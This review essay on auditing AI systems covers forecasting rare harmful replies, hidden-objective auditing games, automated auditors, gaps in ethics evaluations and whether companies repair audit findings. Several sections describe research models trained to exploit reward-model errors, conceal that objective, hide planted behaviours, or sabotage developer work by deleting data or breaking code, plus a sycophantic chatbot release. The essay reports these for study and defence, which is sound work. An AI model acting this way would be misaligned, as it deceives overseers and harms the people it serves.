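In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful reply, which they call its elicitation probability. A prompt that produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries will almost certainly look harmless in a single run, but its elicitation probability of 0.0001 distinguishes it from a prompt that is ten times as likely to produce one. Much of the risk often comes from a few prompts with the highest probabilities.

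They found that the highest elicitation probability rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. If p is the probability for the worst of n prompts, −log₁₀ p shrinks by about the same proportion each time n is multiplied by ten. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^−4 and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−3, −log₁₀ p has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the pattern continues, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about 1.69 for 100,000. An auditor who had tested only 1,000 prompts could therefore predict that the worst of 100,000 would succeed about 2% of the time (10^−1.69 ≈ 0.02). In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values instead of relying on two.

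They tried the method on Claude models, using prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the worst single prompt, 72% of forecasts were that close across all the sample sizes they tried. Some missed by much more, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Of these worst-prompt forecasts, 34% understated the risk, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

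Three methods from 2026 make the probabilities themselves cheaper to measure:

- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples replies from an unsafe model, which produces harmful ones often, and then reweights them according to how likely the model under test is to produce them. It can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition.
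- *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often severe behavior occurs over a defined range of prompts. It works through an API, so an outsider can use it. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling, but only for behavior common enough to check that way.
- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift effort toward half-written replies that seem to be heading for a failure. They use signals from inside the model to choose them, so an auditor who can only send queries could not apply the method.

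Together these methods answer the complaint that small tests cannot detect rare failures. They don't help when test prompts differ from those in real use. Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and their simulated users' prompts from the same source, but they point out that real attackers adapt to the model. Their forecasts also covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, while popular chatbots receive billions a day. The methods also require someone to choose in advance which behavior to test for. OpenAI's release checks in April 2025 didn't include a test for sycophancy, so the company had no measurements from which to forecast it.

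### Four teams and a hidden objective

An auditor has to search to find a problem that nobody has named. The best-known trial of such a search is the game that Goyal and colleagues cite, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025 and describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Only some of the teams found the model's hidden objective.

One group of researchers prepared the model, a version of Claude. During training, many chatbots receive scores from a reward model, a second AI system that imitates human ratings. The researchers made up 52 errors in this scoring, for example that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it does not belong. They trained Claude on invented documents describing all 52 errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five. It had acquired a general tendency to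 do whatever reward models were supposed to score highly, whether or not this served the user. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this tendency when questioned.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and two of these could also use sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, could only query the model.

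| Team | Access | What it did | Time spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Looked at which internal features responded to text about worrying behavior | 1.5 hours by one person | Found the objective |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Listed odd behaviors, then traced them to internal features | 11 hours; 31 hours of work in total | Found the objective |
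| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | Drew suspicious phrases out of the model, then searched the data for them | 6 hours; 10 hours of work in total | Found the objective |
| 4 | Queries only | Questioned the model | Over 14 hours; over 70 hours of work in total | Did not find it; identified under 15% of the related behaviors |

The game is good evidence that a search can succeed even when the searchers don't know what they are looking for and the model does not reveal it in ordinary conversation. The incriminating documents made up only 0.01% of the main body of training data that the teams received. The game also shows that a failed search proves little. If the fourth team had been auditing a real product, its failure to find the objective after 70 hours of work might have looked like a sign of safety.

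Access to the data seems to have mattered more than access to the weights, because the third team had the weights but only queried the model and searched the data. That may not be true of real audits. Marks and colleagues had put the explanation for the model's behavior into its training documents in plain words, and they acknowledge that this may have made the game unrealistically easy for teams that could search them. Real faults may come from millions of examples, none of which explains the fault. Four teams of different sizes and backgrounds are also too few for a firm comparison of methods. The game included no model without a fault, so it could not show how often auditors raise a false alarm.

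A later game did include benign models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor two benign models and three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenarios. The auditor, a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to reach a verdict. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

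Without him, the audit would have failed for two of the three saboteurs. Petri's scores for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the averages and the overall summary hid it. He found it by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself. The case was easy in one respect, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to evade an audit. Treutlein and colleagues list subtler sabotage and models' awareness of being tested among the things still to study.

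### Automated auditors

Petri is the most widely used of several tools that use AI to do the searching. Anthropic investigated Claude Opus 4 with human-led and automated methods before releasing it in 2025, and launched Petri that October. In Petri, one model invents a situation, plays the user and simulates any software involved. The model under test responds, often over many turns, and a third model scores the transcript. Anthropic says that it has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and that AISI has made the tool a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

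These tools overcome some weaknesses of prepared questions, since they can hold long conversations and follow up on a suspicious reply. They also avoid the limit set by the rule of three in one sense, because an auditor who searches where failures are likely can find them with far fewer tests than random sampling would need. Petri found sabotage even in models that committed flagrant sabotage in fewer than 1% of replies on a sample of ordinary coding work.

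In exchange, the auditor gives up the statistical guarantee. The 2026 version of Petri ran 181 scenarios on each model, using two auditor models and three judges, for 1,086 scores per model. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on the largely arbitrary number of scenarios that invite bad behavior. A model with half another's score is probably better in these scenarios, but nobody can convert the score into a number of failures per million users.

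Researchers can more easily judge how much an automated auditor misses when they already know what a model is hiding. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to disclose it. An automated investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58.0%.

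Even with the best tool and ten guesses, the investigator missed the planted behavior in about two runs out of five. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. With that tool, it exceeded 80% for models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it, but the gains mostly disappeared for the hardest models, which had learned from examples. Tools that inspect a model's internals helped less than the best query-based ones. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but did not help the investigator, which did not use them, could not distinguish the useful evidence from the rest, or drew the wrong conclusion. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger model might do better.

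*ANCHOR* (2026) argues that existing automated auditors, when asked to play a malicious user with a catastrophic aim, either refuse or fail to get harmful work out of the system, and that this makes estimates of the risk too low. It proposes auditors that can play such users against AI agents, in scenarios based on real cases of misuse.

When an automated auditor finds a failure, the company still has to decide how much it matters. In a 2026 account of its audits, Anthropic advises caution about its own estimates of how often a failure occurs, because it deliberately searched for interesting failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. A similar situation may never arise in real use or may arise every day, and an auditor needs records of how people use the product to find out which.

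## Which ethical issues do audits examine, and which do they leave out?

Better search methods help only with the issues that somebody decides to search for. The best evidence on which issues those are comes from reviews of published tests. These reviews are an imperfect guide to audits because they can't include companies' private tests or what auditors learn from documents and staff.

### What developers and outsiders publish

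Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers had published with new models and 248 sources that appeared later, mostly studies and leaderboards by outsiders. They gave each source a score for how much detail it contained on an issue:

- 0 if it reported no evaluation;
- 1 for a vague statement, such as a remark that the company checks for bias;
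- 2 for a concrete result, such as a score on a named benchmark;
- 3 for a result with enough detail for readers to understand how the evaluators had reached it.

The rules for environmental and financial cost were more lenient, and a developer could score 1 just by naming the type of chip it had used. To check the scoring, two people independently scored 390 items and agreed exactly on 85%.

| Issue | Release reports with any information | Average score of companies' release reports | Results from outsiders |
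|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content (hate speech, violence, culturally offensive images) | 50% | 0.97 | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 0.51 | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 0.59 | 154 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 35% | 0.70 | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 0.76 | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 0.30 | 162 |
| Data and moderation labor | 8% | 0.13 | 0 |

The last column counts each model a source tested as a separate result. Developers and outsiders both concentrated on sensitive content, though half of the release reports had nothing even on that. Only 15 of the 186 reports contained anything about the people who label data and moderate content. Reuel and colleagues found no outside results on this work, but they searched mainly for peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards that evaluate models, so they would probably have missed a newspaper's investigation of a labeling contractor.

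Developers' evaluations of their own models scored 0.77 on average, and outsiders' evaluations scored 2.64. The comparison makes developers look worse than they are, because a developer received a zero for every issue its release report omitted, while an outside study of bias wasn't marked down for ignoring electricity use. The scores also measure only how well a source described its test, so a poor test could score high.

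The study left out evaluations that AISI, METR and Apollo Research carried out with developers, because these dealt with other subjects, such as biosecurity. Outsiders with unusually close access to the companies therefore mostly examined other dangers.

Developers now disclose less about some issues than they used to. The average score for environmental cost fell from 2.25 for four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for 11 models released in the third quarter of 2025. Part of the fall may be due to a change in who was releasing models, since universities and nonprofits scored higher on this issue than companies. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines when they compared successive models from the same developer. Meta, for instance, reported its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release.

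The trend for bias is less clear. The average fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 but rose to 1.09 in the third. Each quarter includes so few models that a handful of detailed reports can change the average a lot. Some results also arrive late. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 came out about a year and a half after the model, when many people had already chosen to use it.

### Why developers leave issues out

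Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models, five of them at for-profit companies. One company employee said that evaluations often ran only if they helped people adopt the product or affected business metrics, or "if regulation forces us." The employee also said that companies gave bias reasonable attention but played it down in the current political climate. Another interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies reported nothing because they did not want to look bad.

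A university researcher said toxic content gets more attention because companies already treat an offensive reply as a risk to their reputation, but see less risk in a chatbot that works worse for some groups than for others.

Other interviewees described practical obstacles. Evaluators lack good methods for several of the issues, and some nonprofits lack the staff. Some companies that rent out computing power will not tell a customer the zip code of the data center. This matters because the same computation can cause very different emissions in different places. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips that each draw 0.7 kilowatts for 2,000 hours:

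10,000 × 0.7 kW × 2,000 h = 14 million kWh

The training causes 700 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions if the local grid emits 0.05 kg per kilowatt-hour, and 9,800 tonnes if the grid emits 0.7 kg.

The researchers found their ten interviewees through their own contacts and referrals, and none worked in Asia, where many of the developers in the study are based. The interviews therefore can't show how common each motive is. But practical obstacles alone don't explain the fall in environmental reporting, because some developers that now report little used to publish more.

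### Sound, video, languages and context

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier review from Google DeepMind, covers more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and December 2023 and identifies three gaps.

They called one the modality gap because most evaluations covered only text. Four tested audio and none tested video, although systems could already produce convincing speech and music. Testers can transcribe speech and run a text test on the transcript, but this loses sarcasm and other meaning carried by tone of voice. A transcript also can't show that a recording imitates a real person.

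The gap had probably not closed by 2025, at least for video. Reuel and colleagues found only one outside result each for Genmo and Lightricks, which make video generators, and both results concerned environmental impact. For CompVis, the research group behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, they found nine outside results on bias and eight on sensitive content. This comparison covers only three developers, and the study does not report separate totals for text, images and video.

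Rauh and colleagues also found few tests for malicious use, for harm to people's autonomy, or for economic and environmental harm. Even popular subjects had narrow coverage. Of the 95 evaluations of stereotypes and toxic content, 23% measured bias by whether a model associated jobs with men or women. This is partly because researchers reuse old tests. Researchers built two of the best-known ones, Winogender and WinoBias, to check whether software could work out whom a pronoun refers to, and others later adopted them as general tests of bias. A model can do well on such a test and still stereotype people by religion, age, disability or class.

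Researchers have since narrowed this gap for autonomy and malicious use. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot was distorting people's beliefs, and developers now routinely test whether models would help with weapons. Developers' reporting on environmental impact, however, has got worse.

The remaining gap was that most evaluations examined a model's outputs in isolation, and few studied how people used the system or how it affected society. Kempermann and colleagues' user profiles and the monitoring of real conversations have narrowed this gap, but they only partly address the harms Cha describes, which depend on a user's own history with a chatbot.

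Standard benchmarks have changed less. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for known risks in predetermined ways. Another 33 searched for new forms of familiar risks, and only two were designed to find unforeseen risks. This is a weaker criticism than it may seem, because a benchmark is a fixed test almost by definition, and automated auditors such as Petri search more freely. But a company that relies on benchmarks will mostly learn about problems it already expected.

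Audits can also miss harms that appear in languages other than English. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, responds to studies in which automated red-teaming found more vulnerabilities than people did, and at lower cost. Those studies measured how thoroughly each method searched a list of harms that developers had drawn up in advance, so neither method could find a harm missing from the list. In a current openly available model's replies to non-English prompts, Gaikwad found harms that English benchmarks had missed. He concludes that evaluators should include people who work in settings unlike the developers' own.

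### Ordinary users in the developers' own audits

Developers' tests can also have the wrong kind of user in mind. Shieh and Monroe-White (2025), in *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, reviewed ten self-audits that companies had published with their language models: five by Anthropic, two each by Google and Meta, and one by OpenAI. These contained 23 evaluations of bias and discrimination, which fell into six groups:

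- refusing harmful requests;
- avoiding toxic language;
- answering multiple-choice questions without relying on stereotypes;
- writing about particular social groups;
- translating pronouns correctly;
- making fair decisions in invented cases, such as whether to offer someone a job.

Shieh and Monroe-White say that 17 of the 23 "see red," meaning that the testers assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke a biased reply or started from openly hateful material. Most people who use a chatbot for homework or a job application are not trying to provoke a biased reply but may still receive one.

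In one of the multiple-choice tests, two pupils, Nancy and Donald, stay behind to talk to their math teacher. The model has to choose who is bad at math, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may pass this test and still produce stereotypes when a teacher makes an ordinary request. In earlier research, Shieh, Monroe-White and others asked models for a story about a star student who helps a struggling one. In one reply, the star was John and the struggling student was Maria, who had recently moved from Mexico.

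Suppose a chatbot writes 200 stories about John and Juan, and Juan is the struggling student in 180 of them. There is nothing wrong with any one of these stories on its own. The harm comes from repetition, which a test that scores one reply at a time will not detect. A toxicity classifier would probably pass all 200, but an auditor who counted the roles would see the pattern.

The review gives other examples of harms that the self-audits were unlikely to reveal. When researchers asked a model to write résumés, it gave women less work experience than men. Automated moderation removed posts in which people described racism they had suffered, because the posts quoted the abuse. Google's translation test checked for wrong pronouns, but the Associated Press reported that a military translation system had confused an Arabic word for "payment" with one for part of a grenade launcher.

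The companies also used AI models to grade their own or each other's systems. OpenAI relied on test material that Google's Perspective software had scored for toxicity, and Anthropic used conversations that OpenAI's moderation software had labeled. An audit is likely to miss the problems that its grading model misses.

The self-audits date from 2023 and 2024, so companies may have improved their tests since. Shieh and Monroe-White also reviewed only the evaluations of bias and discrimination, and some of their best examples come from their own earlier work. Still, outside researchers had found the biased stories and résumés by sending ordinary requests to the models, something the companies could have done before release.

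### Three reasons for a gap

Some gaps exist because nobody has tried to fill them. These include the stories about John and Maria, untested languages and most harms in generated video. To fill them, an auditor needs only ordinary access, some money and testers who know what to look for. Privacy is harder to audit. Evaluators have tried, but they do not yet have reliable methods for all of it.

In other cases the developer holds the data. Outsiders can run an openly available model and measure its electricity use, but they have to estimate a private model's use. They also can't know how many people labeled the training data, in which countries, or for what pay, unless the developer or its contractors disclose this.

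Disclosure has been getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they revealed about their models. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though the two figures are not fully comparable because the 2025 index changed the questions and added new companies. But some companies did stop disclosing some information. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the electricity use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not.

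The index also shows that secrecy is largely a choice, since IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Where a company has a good reason for secrecy, an auditor could still check the details in confidence.

Finally, testing a system cannot reveal some issues, because they depend on what people do with it. If two phone companies buy the same chatbot, and one dismisses its call-center workers while the other trains its workers for different jobs, the chatbot will give the same answers at both companies. Reuel and colleagues left such effects on society out of their count because they depend on how people use a model, and developers often know little about that when they release it.

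The issues an audit can cover depend on whether the auditor examines the system or the company. A model audit cannot cover data labor, but a governance audit can. Neither can cover job losses at a customer's company unless the auditor also examines the customer.

### Issue by issue

The table applies these distinctions to eight issues. Its answers are judgments that assume an auditor with good access and a company that wants to cooperate.

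| Issue | Can an audit detect it? | Could the audited company fix it? | Who else must act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Often, by comparing replies across names, groups and languages; the auditor must first choose a definition of fairness | Partly; an improvement on one measure can worsen another | Employers, schools and others who act on the output; lawmakers who define discrimination |
| Privacy | Partly; testers can extract memorized data, but need records to see how the company handles conversations | Mostly, for its own storage and future training; it can't recall model weights that people have downloaded | Data protection authorities; companies that build on the model |
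| Misinformation | False answers, yes; their effect on what people believe, only with further research | It can reduce errors, but can't stop people from spreading falsehoods | Social media platforms, publishers, schools |
| Emotional dependence | Partly, from records of long conversations and studies that follow users for months | Partly, through the chatbot's tone, memory and limits on use, perhaps at a cost to its business | Clinicians, families, regulators |
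| Copyright | Copied passages, yes; the use of works in training, only with access to the data | It can license or remove works, but may have to retrain the model | Courts and legislatures that decide what is lawful; rights holders |
| Data labor | Not by testing the model; contracts, pay records and interviews can reveal it | Mostly, through its own pay and its terms for contractors | Contractors, labor inspectors, unions |
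| Environmental cost | Yes, with records of electricity, water and hardware; outsiders can only estimate | Partly, through smaller models, cleaner power and the choice of sites | Data center operators, utilities, planning authorities |
| Job loss | Not by testing the product; employers' records and labor statistics can help | Very little, except among its own staff | Employers, governments, unions |

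How much attention an issue gets does not depend on how likely it is to be fixed. Data labor received the least coverage in Reuel and colleagues' study, yet a developer has more control over its contractors' pay than over whether people believe a false answer. An auditor could find out within weeks whether labelers had received what they were owed under their contracts.

Some of the answers would change with the type of system. A developer that keeps its model's weights private can correct a privacy fault for every user at once, but if it has released them, people can keep running the faulty version. Dependence is easier to detect in a companion app, which is built for long personal conversations, than in a general chatbot that people use mainly for work.

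Better measurement will not settle the legal questions in the table. An auditor can establish that a model was trained on a novelist's books and reproduces two pages of one of them, but a court must decide whether the developer needed permission.

### Whether more audits would close the gaps

One reading of this evidence is that auditors should do more. Researchers found the biased stories with cheap, simple methods that the companies had not used, and developers' past environmental reporting shows that they can publish the figures. Encarnación and colleagues add that, without a system that gives approved researchers access to what chatbots tell the public, independent audits are one of the only ways for outsiders to examine these products.

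Broader audits would help much more than additional audits of the current kind. More tests for toxic language, for example, would not reveal how much data workers are paid or how much electricity a model uses. Ambitious proposals can also omit these issues. None of the four risk categories that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover is about energy use or the treatment of data workers.

For data that developers hold, a disclosure law may do more than an audit. A law could require every developer to publish its electricity use in a standard form, as Reuel and colleagues suggest when they call for reporting templates and shared systems for energy data. Auditors would still be useful for checking the figures, because a company that wants to look clean might leave out a data center.

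The other reading is that audits can't address some issues. This is true of job loss, which a government can measure by asking employers and ease through training, benefits or taxes, without much help from an AI auditor. It is also largely true of the beliefs people form after reading false stories from many sources, when only some of those stories were made with AI.

Some gaps in what audits cover may also be better left unfilled. Rauh and colleagues point out that an auditor who compares results for different ethnic groups or sexual orientations needs people to reveal these traits, which can put them at risk. Tests also tend to force fluid identities into fixed categories. Some communities may not want to take part, because of the work involved or because inclusion would mean surveillance.

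This reading doesn't apply to every neglected issue, though. An auditor with the right records could answer many questions about data labor and environmental impact, but couldn't decide how much electricity use a chatbot justifies. Companies would find it convenient if people regarded both issues as social questions too large for an audit.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts, takes a position between the two readings. It concludes that evaluations are not enough to show that a model is safe, but that enough effort could overcome many of their weaknesses. It considers them most useful at present for exploring risks, less useful for investigating a particular company, and least ready to serve as a test that a model must pass before release. That ranking fits the gaps described here, since an incomplete search can help a regulator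 decide what to investigate even though it can't show that a model is safe.

Auditors can at least list the issues they did not examine. Most of the tests they rely on do not do this. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks stated which risks they left out.

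## Do audit findings lead to repairs?

Even a correct audit finding helps people only if someone at the company accepts it and fixes the fault, and the fix lasts. A skeptic could agree that the tests are excellent and still doubt that this happens often.

### From the finding to the fix

In the earlier example, a support chatbot congratulated a clinician, who was playing a patient with an eating disorder, on skipping lunch. Five steps lie between that conversation and a chatbot that has reliably stopped doing this:

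- report: the auditor sends the startup the conversation, along with the chatbot's version and settings, so that its staff can reproduce the fault;
- acknowledgment: the startup confirms or disputes the finding and makes somebody responsible for it;
- repair: the startup changes the chatbot's instructions, asks the developer to change the model, or withdraws the product;
- verification: somebody other than the person who made the repair tests it, using new conversations as well as the original one;
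- follow-up: the auditor tests again months later, since an update to the model may have brought the fault back.

A finding can get stuck at any of these five steps. If each step succeeded four times in five, only about a third of findings would get through them all (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

Outside evaluators often have trouble with the first step toward a repair, which is reporting the flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a proposal for disclosing flaws in general-purpose AI, lists three obstacles: AI researchers have no habit of filing flaw reports, companies offer few bug bounties or other channels for them, and outside evaluators have no legal protection. It recommends borrowing flaw reports and disclosure programs from software security, where they are long established. *FLARE-AI* (2026), also on flaw reporting, adds that policy discussions tend to center on tests that developers or their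 contractors run before release, although independent researchers can respond quickly to problems that emerge later.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes three options for a company whose reviewer has found that it does not follow its own safety policy. The company can keep developing and releasing models while it deals with the findings, but then it has little incentive to hurry. It can fix only the findings it agrees with, though it may settle for inadequate fixes because it wants to proceed. Or it can hold back certain releases until it complies in every area. This last option gives outsiders the most assurance but burdens the company the most, so the company will probably want to check first that the reviewer is right.

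### Findings without a documented response

The most direct evidence on how AI companies respond to audit findings comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler published in November 2026. They drew 1,120 distinct findings from 449 evaluation reports on frontier AI that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

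Many findings in such reports require no repair, so the researchers narrowed the list to adverse findings. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to a possible safety hazard of a kind that developers' own published safety frameworks recognize. The researchers classed 211 findings as adverse, and 179 of those also met their preset criteria for significant risk.

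For each of the 179 findings, they looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. They found no such response for 154 findings, or 86%.

Suppose a government institute reports that a chatbot gives useful help with a cyberattack. If the company announces a new filter and credits the institute's report, the finding counts as having received a response. If the company adds the same filter but mentions only "improved safeguards" in its release notes, the finding counts as having received none, even though the chatbot is equally safe.

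The main caveat is that companies may have repaired faults without saying so, because the details could help attackers and admitting a fault could invite a lawsuit. The 86% is therefore the share of faults with no public evidence of repair, and the share that companies left alone may be much lower. For companies to have repaired more than half of the 179 faults, they would need to have fixed at least 65 of the 154 in that group, or about 42%. That is possible, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

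The count of 25 responses may also overstate the number of repairs, because a company can document a new safeguard that does not work. Companies had only a few months to respond to the latest reports before the study came out.

Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that publishing a finding is enough to get the problem fixed. Developers themselves treat these kinds of hazards as serious, so their silence is harder to explain as a disagreement about values. Outsiders usually can't find out whether a company has dealt with a particular danger. The study provides little evidence about issues that safety frameworks tend to omit, such as the pay of data workers, and companies could be better or worse at repairing those.

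Policymakers did not make up for this. The Belfer Center researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. They also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. This conclusion is plausible, but their count of responses does not test it.

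### A second look at Gender Shades

Some audits have been followed by repairs. Raji and colleagues credit outside investigations of algorithms with recalls, radical redesigns and successful lawsuits, but warn that audited companies can ignore the results. The best-documented case is Gender Shades, the audit of facial analysis software, because one of its creators later retested the products.

The first audit, in 2017, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its product as Face++. The programs classified faces as male or female, and made few mistakes with lighter-skinned men but many with darker-skinned women. The auditors sent their paper to the companies in December 2017 with the company names removed, then published it with the names in February 2018.

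*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same set of faces in August 2018 and added two companies the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups of faces.

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
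|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (named) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM (named) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos (not named) | no test | 6.6% | no test | 22.5 |
| Amazon (not named) | no test | 8.7% | no test | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of receiving the results. IBM took 66 days, and the other two took just over six months. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

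The comparison is suggestive evidence that naming a company makes it repair its product, but it was not an experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products may have improved too, from a worse starting point. Kairos had also responded publicly to the first audit, so it knew about the problem even though the audit had not named it.

The retest also shows why someone other than the company should verify a repair. IBM had run its own version of the audit on its new software and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only results with a confidence score of at least 99%, which left out the cases where mistakes are more likely.

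Megvii illustrates the caveat about the Belfer Center study. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, so they would have counted under a rule requiring explicit attribution. Megvii seemed the least responsive of the three, at least in English-language sources, and a researcher who relied on those sources would probably have recorded no response from it. Yet its gap shrank by about 30 points.

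The repairs were narrow, however. A program that recognizes women better may still mistake one person for another, and in 2019 NIST found large racial differences in how often facial recognition programs make that error. One repair effort also created a new problem. To get more varied training data, IBM collected photographs from Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset.

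Larger changes came in June 2020, after anti-racism protests across the United States. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law regulated it. Campaigners had cited Gender Shades for two years by then, but the protests make it impossible to say how much the audit contributed. The companies were also deciding whether police should have the software at all, which no accuracy test could settle.

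### Repairs to generative systems

The Gender Shades fault was easy to repair because each photograph had a right answer, the companies could improve their products with better data, and the improvements made the products more accurate overall. A chatbot that flatters its users is harder to repair because there is no set of right answers to check it against, and the company may lose some of its users' attention by fixing it.

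Developers do repair generative systems after outsiders test them, and Brundage and colleagues report such repairs after British and American institutes tested models before release. Repairs are easiest at that stage because the company has not yet promised the product to anyone and the examiner is still at work. But they say only in general terms that problems were fixed. To judge the repairs, readers would also need to know how serious the faults were, how many others remained, and whether the institutes tested again.

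OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists checking safety claims and protecting against blind spots among the purposes of outside testing. An auditor can do both without anyone repairing a fault, so the existence of a testing program is weak evidence that faults get repaired.

OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, which shows how quickly a company can act when it wants to. But it acted on what it saw once the public was using the product, and no outside audit prompted the withdrawal. An auditor who checked only that OpenAI had withdrawn the update would have marked the problem as solved, even though the company's chief executive had also called the restored version too sycophantic.

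Outside examiners could take on more of the steps that follow an audit finding. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes evaluators with employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, who could set a deadline for repairs and then check them. These evaluators could see repairs that the company never announces. The public would benefit only if the evaluators could publish the results, which would fill the gap in the public record that the Belfer Center researchers encountered.

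### What New York City requires of employers

A legal duty might lead to repairs when publicity doesn't. New York City's Local Law 144, which has applied since July 2023, is one of the first laws to require audits of commercial algorithms, and researchers have studied it closely. It covers hiring and promotion tools rather than generative AI. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers may not use such a tool unless they ensure that it has had a bias audit and give the required notices.

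An independent auditor must examine the tool every year. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two, the auditor calculates how often the tool selects people or gives them an above-median score. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

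The law does not require the employer to repair anything. The hiring tool described at the start has an impact ratio of 0.70 for women, below the four-fifths guideline. An employer in New York City could publish that figure, notify candidates and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Federal rules against discrimination would still apply, but a different agency enforces them. The law's supporters expected that job seekers would avoid biased employers, and that employers would then choose fairer tools.

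The duty also applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. An employer is covered if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software and have different obligations, depending on how each describes its decisions.

### What researchers found on employers' websites

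For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The team verified 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool, or may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. Others may have sent notices by email or put the report where nobody could find it. The researchers call this "null compliance," because an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether there should have been one. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

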